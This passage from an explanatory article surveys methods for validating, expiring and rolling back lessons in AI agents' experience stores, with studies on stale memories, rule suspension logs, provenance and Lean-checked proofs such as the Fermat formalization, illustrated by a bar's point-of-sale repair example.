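Pairing the runs task by task can make a test much more sensitive. In *Evolver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents, each with two models, on 80 tasks with and without stored experience, giving 320 pairs of runs. Success rose from 266 runs (83.13%) without stored experience to 280 (87.50%) with it. Treated as two separate samples, these results differ by only 1.6 standard errors.

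In 265 pairs, both runs succeeded, so the stored experience must have turned 15 failures into successes and one success into a failure. If the experience made no difference, the 16 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The true figure is less extreme because each task appears in four pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The system also gave priority to experience from the same task, so the experiment measures how much stored experience helps with repeated tasks.

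Hundreds of runs are necessary only when the result varies by chance. The bar's program does the same thing every time it starts from the same state, so two runs can show whether the restart or the upgrade fixed it.

### Testing transfer

The usual test of transfer compares the gain on held-out tasks with the gain on the tasks that produced the lessons. For retail tasks, EDV's store added 6.4 points on the tasks it was built from and 4.8 on held-out ones, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. Lessons from an agent reflecting alone added 0.7 points on the tasks that produced them and 0.1 on held-out ones. The stores tested on held-out tasks were built from half as many tasks, which may explain part of the drop.

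A held-out task can still be so similar to an old one that the agent only has to copy the answer. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues gave their agent the names of useful functions from earlier solutions, but not their order or settings. Success on 20 validation tasks was 88.0% with the names alone and 83.3% with the full sequences. The difference is about one task, so it is weak evidence that copying hurt performance, but the agent didn't need the full solutions.

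Testing a lesson under changed conditions means altering something the lesson depends on. For example, testing the bar's lesson on a program that can load a new library without restarting would show that the lesson's explanation is false.

A store also needs testing with each model that will use it. When GLM-4.7 solved the tasks instead of MiniMax-M2.1, three retrieved lessons from EDV's store raised its success rate from 78.1% to 88.6%. This test is limited because GLM-4.7 had helped build the store.

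*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) shows that whether an agent follows an outdated note can depend heavily on the model. The researchers gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a current fact from an authoritative source and an outdated note that contradicted it. For example, a calendar listed a meeting in Room B, while the note had it in Room A. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note 19% of the time, and the others almost never did. When the researchers made the note look newer and more convincing, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest every time.

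Dating the note just one day later than the current fact caused most of the recency effect. A system that rewrites old lessons and gives them the date of the rewrite could cause the same problem. Including a note's age and source helped all four models, but resolving the conflict before anything entered the prompt worked much better, with nearly perfect accuracy.

### Noticing that a memory is out of date

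A lesson can pass all these tests and later become false, often without anyone telling the agent. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The statements don't contradict each other, but an assistant should stop suggesting cycling after the second one.

*STALE* contains 400 such scenarios. In half, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. The relevant remarks are scattered through up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. Each scenario comes with a direct question about the old fact, a request that wrongly assumes the fact still holds, and a request that doesn't mention the fact but depends on it.

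| System and type of change | Direct question | False assumption | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, related fact | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the existing systems, at 55.2%. When asked, it could usually report that a fact was out of date, but it often complied with requests that assumed the fact was still current.

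LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56.1% of those wrongly, so retrieval wasn't the main problem. The outdated memory was among the three closest matches to a new remark in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of these memories for updating.

When CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, stores something new, a model looks for memories that the new information could affect, including ones on other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as outdated or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the request contained no hint, so marking a memory correctly doesn't ensure that the model plans accordingly.

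Scores have since risen, and *TRACE* (2026) reports 91% and 90% on two groups of the related-fact scenarios, using a Gemini model. Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved, although the user could be on holiday.

When a new fact directly replaces an old one, simpler methods are enough. In a test of such updates, *TEPA* (2026) scored 89.0% when it withdrew outdated memories and 63.0% when it did not, but always keeping the latest value also scored 89.0%. The quality of the model that maintains the store also matters. In *StaleBench* (2026), the current value ranked first for 79.3% of queries when a larger model maintained the store and 58.7% when a smaller one did.

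These are mostly facts about people, but lessons go out of date the same way. If the bar replaces its ordering system, a lesson about restarting the old program becomes outdated, even though the announcement won't mention that lesson.

### A log for every rule

In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose suspending failed lessons rather than deleting them, as part of what they call insight governance. An agent that deletes a lesson as soon as it fails may have to learn it again if old conditions return, but it will follow outdated advice if it keeps everything.

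Their agent looks at a chart of a share price over 20 days and predicts its direction over the next five. Each of its rules consists of a pattern to look for in the chart and a correction to make. After every batch of about 16 predictions, three roles, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, update the rules:

1. The critic compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules, sees what the price actually did, and judges which rules helped or hurt.
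2. The proposer adds these judgments to each rule's log, together with the conditions at the time. It also writes new rules for errors that no rule covers, but never rewrites an old one.
3. The curator suspends rules with consistently bad records. It also maintains guidelines on which rules take priority and when to ignore them all.

A suspended rule no longer enters the prompt, but the rule and its log stay in the store. The proposer can see why the rule failed and avoid writing it again, and the curator can restore it if conditions change. The proposer never rewrites a rule, so the log always refers to the current wording, whereas ExpeL's votes can refer to an earlier one.

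The agent learned from the prices of five large American technology companies from 2013 to 2016 and made predictions for 2017.

| Method | Correct direction | Average return per trade | Largest loss from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 51.2% | 0.16% | 34.5% |
| Keep every rule | 46.3% | −0.08% | 35.2% |
| Score rules and edit them in place | 51.1% | 0.14% | 24.4% |
| Logs, suspension and guidelines | 56.5% | 0.33% | 13.0% |

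The agent did worse when it kept every rule than when it had none. The full method scored 5.3 points higher than using no rules. Accuracy varied by only one to three points between the five runs of each method, so randomness in the model probably doesn't explain the gain.

The evidence is weaker for other markets. All five runs used the same year and the same companies, whose prices often move together. The market mostly rose over the period, and the comparison doesn't include a strategy that always predicts a rise. The full method also differs from the others in several ways at once, so it's unclear how much the logs alone contribute. Being able to revive a rule is one of the main arguments for suspending it, but Cui and colleagues don't describe any case of a rule being revived.

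A short log can also be misleading. A rule that is right half the time has a 36% chance of being wrong at least five times out of eight, so a curator who acts on eight results will often suspend a rule because of bad luck. This is another reason to suspend rules instead of deleting them, because the curator can then reverse the mistake.

### Expiry, rollback and provenance

Some systems also downgrade lessons that have gone unused. In the store built by Liu and colleagues, a verified entry becomes unverified if no task confirms it for five rounds. Their experiment lasted three rounds, so it couldn't show whether this helps. Such a rule can downgrade a correct lesson about a rare problem just because the problem hasn't come up.

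Testing the whole store at once takes much less computation than testing each entry. After each round of learning, Liu and colleagues' agent attempted 20 validation tasks, from which it never drew lessons. If its success rate fell by more than five points from the previous round, the system restored the earlier store.

| Round | Entries | Validation tasks | Test tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
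| 1 | 256 | 81.0% | 78.0% | Accept |
| 2 | 334 | 88.0% | 80.0% | Accept |
| 3 | 386 | 80.0% | 75.5% | Restore round 2 |

In round 3, the score on the validation tasks fell by a large amount compared with the variation between runs. The score on the test tasks also fell, but that could be due to chance. Restoring round 2 removed all 52 new entries, including any good ones, because the test doesn't identify which entries caused the fall. The rule would also allow a slow decline, since a store could lose four points in every round and still pass each time. Comparing each round with the best earlier one would prevent this.

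Restoring an old version is simple only if nothing else has changed since. Lessons written from attempts that followed a withdrawn lesson can contain the same error, so the system needs provenance records to find them. The owner of the bar's system can look up every attempt that had the lesson about the date library in its prompt, then every lesson that a model wrote from those attempts, then every attempt that used those lessons, and so on. The attempts can stay because they are still accurate records of what happened, but the lessons found this way need a new test before agents use them again.

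*Evolver* keeps stored items separate from the records of their origin and approval. A reviewer can quarantine, approve or revoke an item without changing its text, which preserves the history. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of retrieving items skip these checks, so a revoked item can still reach the prompt.

In their survey, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". They also point out that stored items lead to actions outside the store. Restoring yesterday's store doesn't undo a purchase or reinstall the old library at three other bars, so the records should link each outside action to the items that led to it.

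### Machine-checked proof

For mathematics and some software, a computer can check the stored item itself. Lean, which checked the proof for AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya construction, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and statements already proved. A theorem that passes is true in every case it covers and can't go out of date.

This check now works at very large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents produced 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days in August 2026. The final proof uses 29,511 smaller theorems.

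The agents shared these theorems through a platform called Prove2Me, which worked much like a store of experience. It recorded which theorems depended on which others and described each one in ordinary language, so that agents could find and reuse one another's results. An agent using a proved theorem didn't need to trust the agent that had written it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the work, shows that agents still had to catch false statements even though Lean checked their proofs. People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, some of which were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, but on the last day a false one passed review. Another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Lean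 would not have accepted a proof of the false statement, so at worst the mistake would have wasted effort.

The final recheck recompiled everything and confirmed that no proofs were circular. If the proof of theorem A uses theorem B, and the proof of B uses A, each proof can pass when checked separately although neither theorem has been established. Two external checkers also examined the result, and one confirmed that the final statement matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Independent checkers matter because proof software can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean, since fixed, to make a false proof appear checked.

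As with LogicGuide, a proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and that statement may not match what someone intended. The company Axiom Math has a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The checker can't detect a wrong translation. People can easily compare a one-line theorem with its translation, but a long program specification is much harder to read.

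Even a proof that the bar's program correctly sums the amounts on every list of orders would not have prevented the wrong takings that morning, because the program was correctly adding up an outdated list. A proved statement can also be useless. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes.

### Matching the check to the possible harm

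The procedure below synthesizes the evidence on reruns, reviews, logs and proofs. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the amounts of money are invented.

It starts with an estimate of what a wrong lesson would cost:

expected loss = *w* · *N* · *H*

Here *w* is the chance that the lesson is wrong, *N* is the number of times agents will use it before someone notices, and *H* is the harm done each time. Of the proposed lessons that Zhu and colleagues labeled, 20% were wrong, so 0.2 is a reasonable first guess for *w*. If agents will use the bar's lesson ten times, and a useless upgrade wastes $5, the expected loss is $10. Two extra runs at $1 each are worthwhile, but 340 are not. If a company plans to use the lesson at 1,000 bars, and each unnecessary upgrade causes $50 of disruption, the expected loss is $10,000, and 340 runs are cheap by comparison.

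| If the lesson is wrong | Check before use | When to suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wastes a few steps | A reliable outcome check | Later attempts tend to go badly |
| Someone gets a wrong result but can correct it | A rerun to test the cause, and review by a different model | One clear contradiction under the stated conditions |
| Many people or large sums are at risk | Paired runs on held-out tasks, and approval by a person | Any confirmed harm, pending investigation |
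| Nobody can undo the damage | A proof or exhaustive test where possible, and a person's approval of every use | Any doubt about the statement or its conditions |

For the bar's lesson, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The system saves the trajectory, the test result and a list of the stored items that were in the prompt. It marks the new lesson as provisional.
2. The agent restores the broken state and only restarts the program. The totals match. It restores the broken state again and installs the new library while keeping the old order list in memory. The total is still too low.
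3. The system withdraws the lesson about the library and keeps it with the results of both runs. The agent writes a new lesson: "If totals are too low, compare the program's order list with the till's record. If the list is out of date, restart the program."
4. The agent tries the new lesson at another bar with an outdated list and at the bakery that entered its prices without tax. It should restart the program at the bar and leave the bakery's alone.
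5. Before using the lesson at 1,000 bars, the company runs a set of held-out repairs with and without it. The company chooses the number of runs according to the smallest improvement that would matter, and counts the repairs that the lesson spoils separately from those it fixes.
6. After release, the system logs every use and its conditions. If a restart fails to correct an outdated list, the system suspends the lesson, finds every later lesson that came from attempts using it, and suspends those until they pass a new test.
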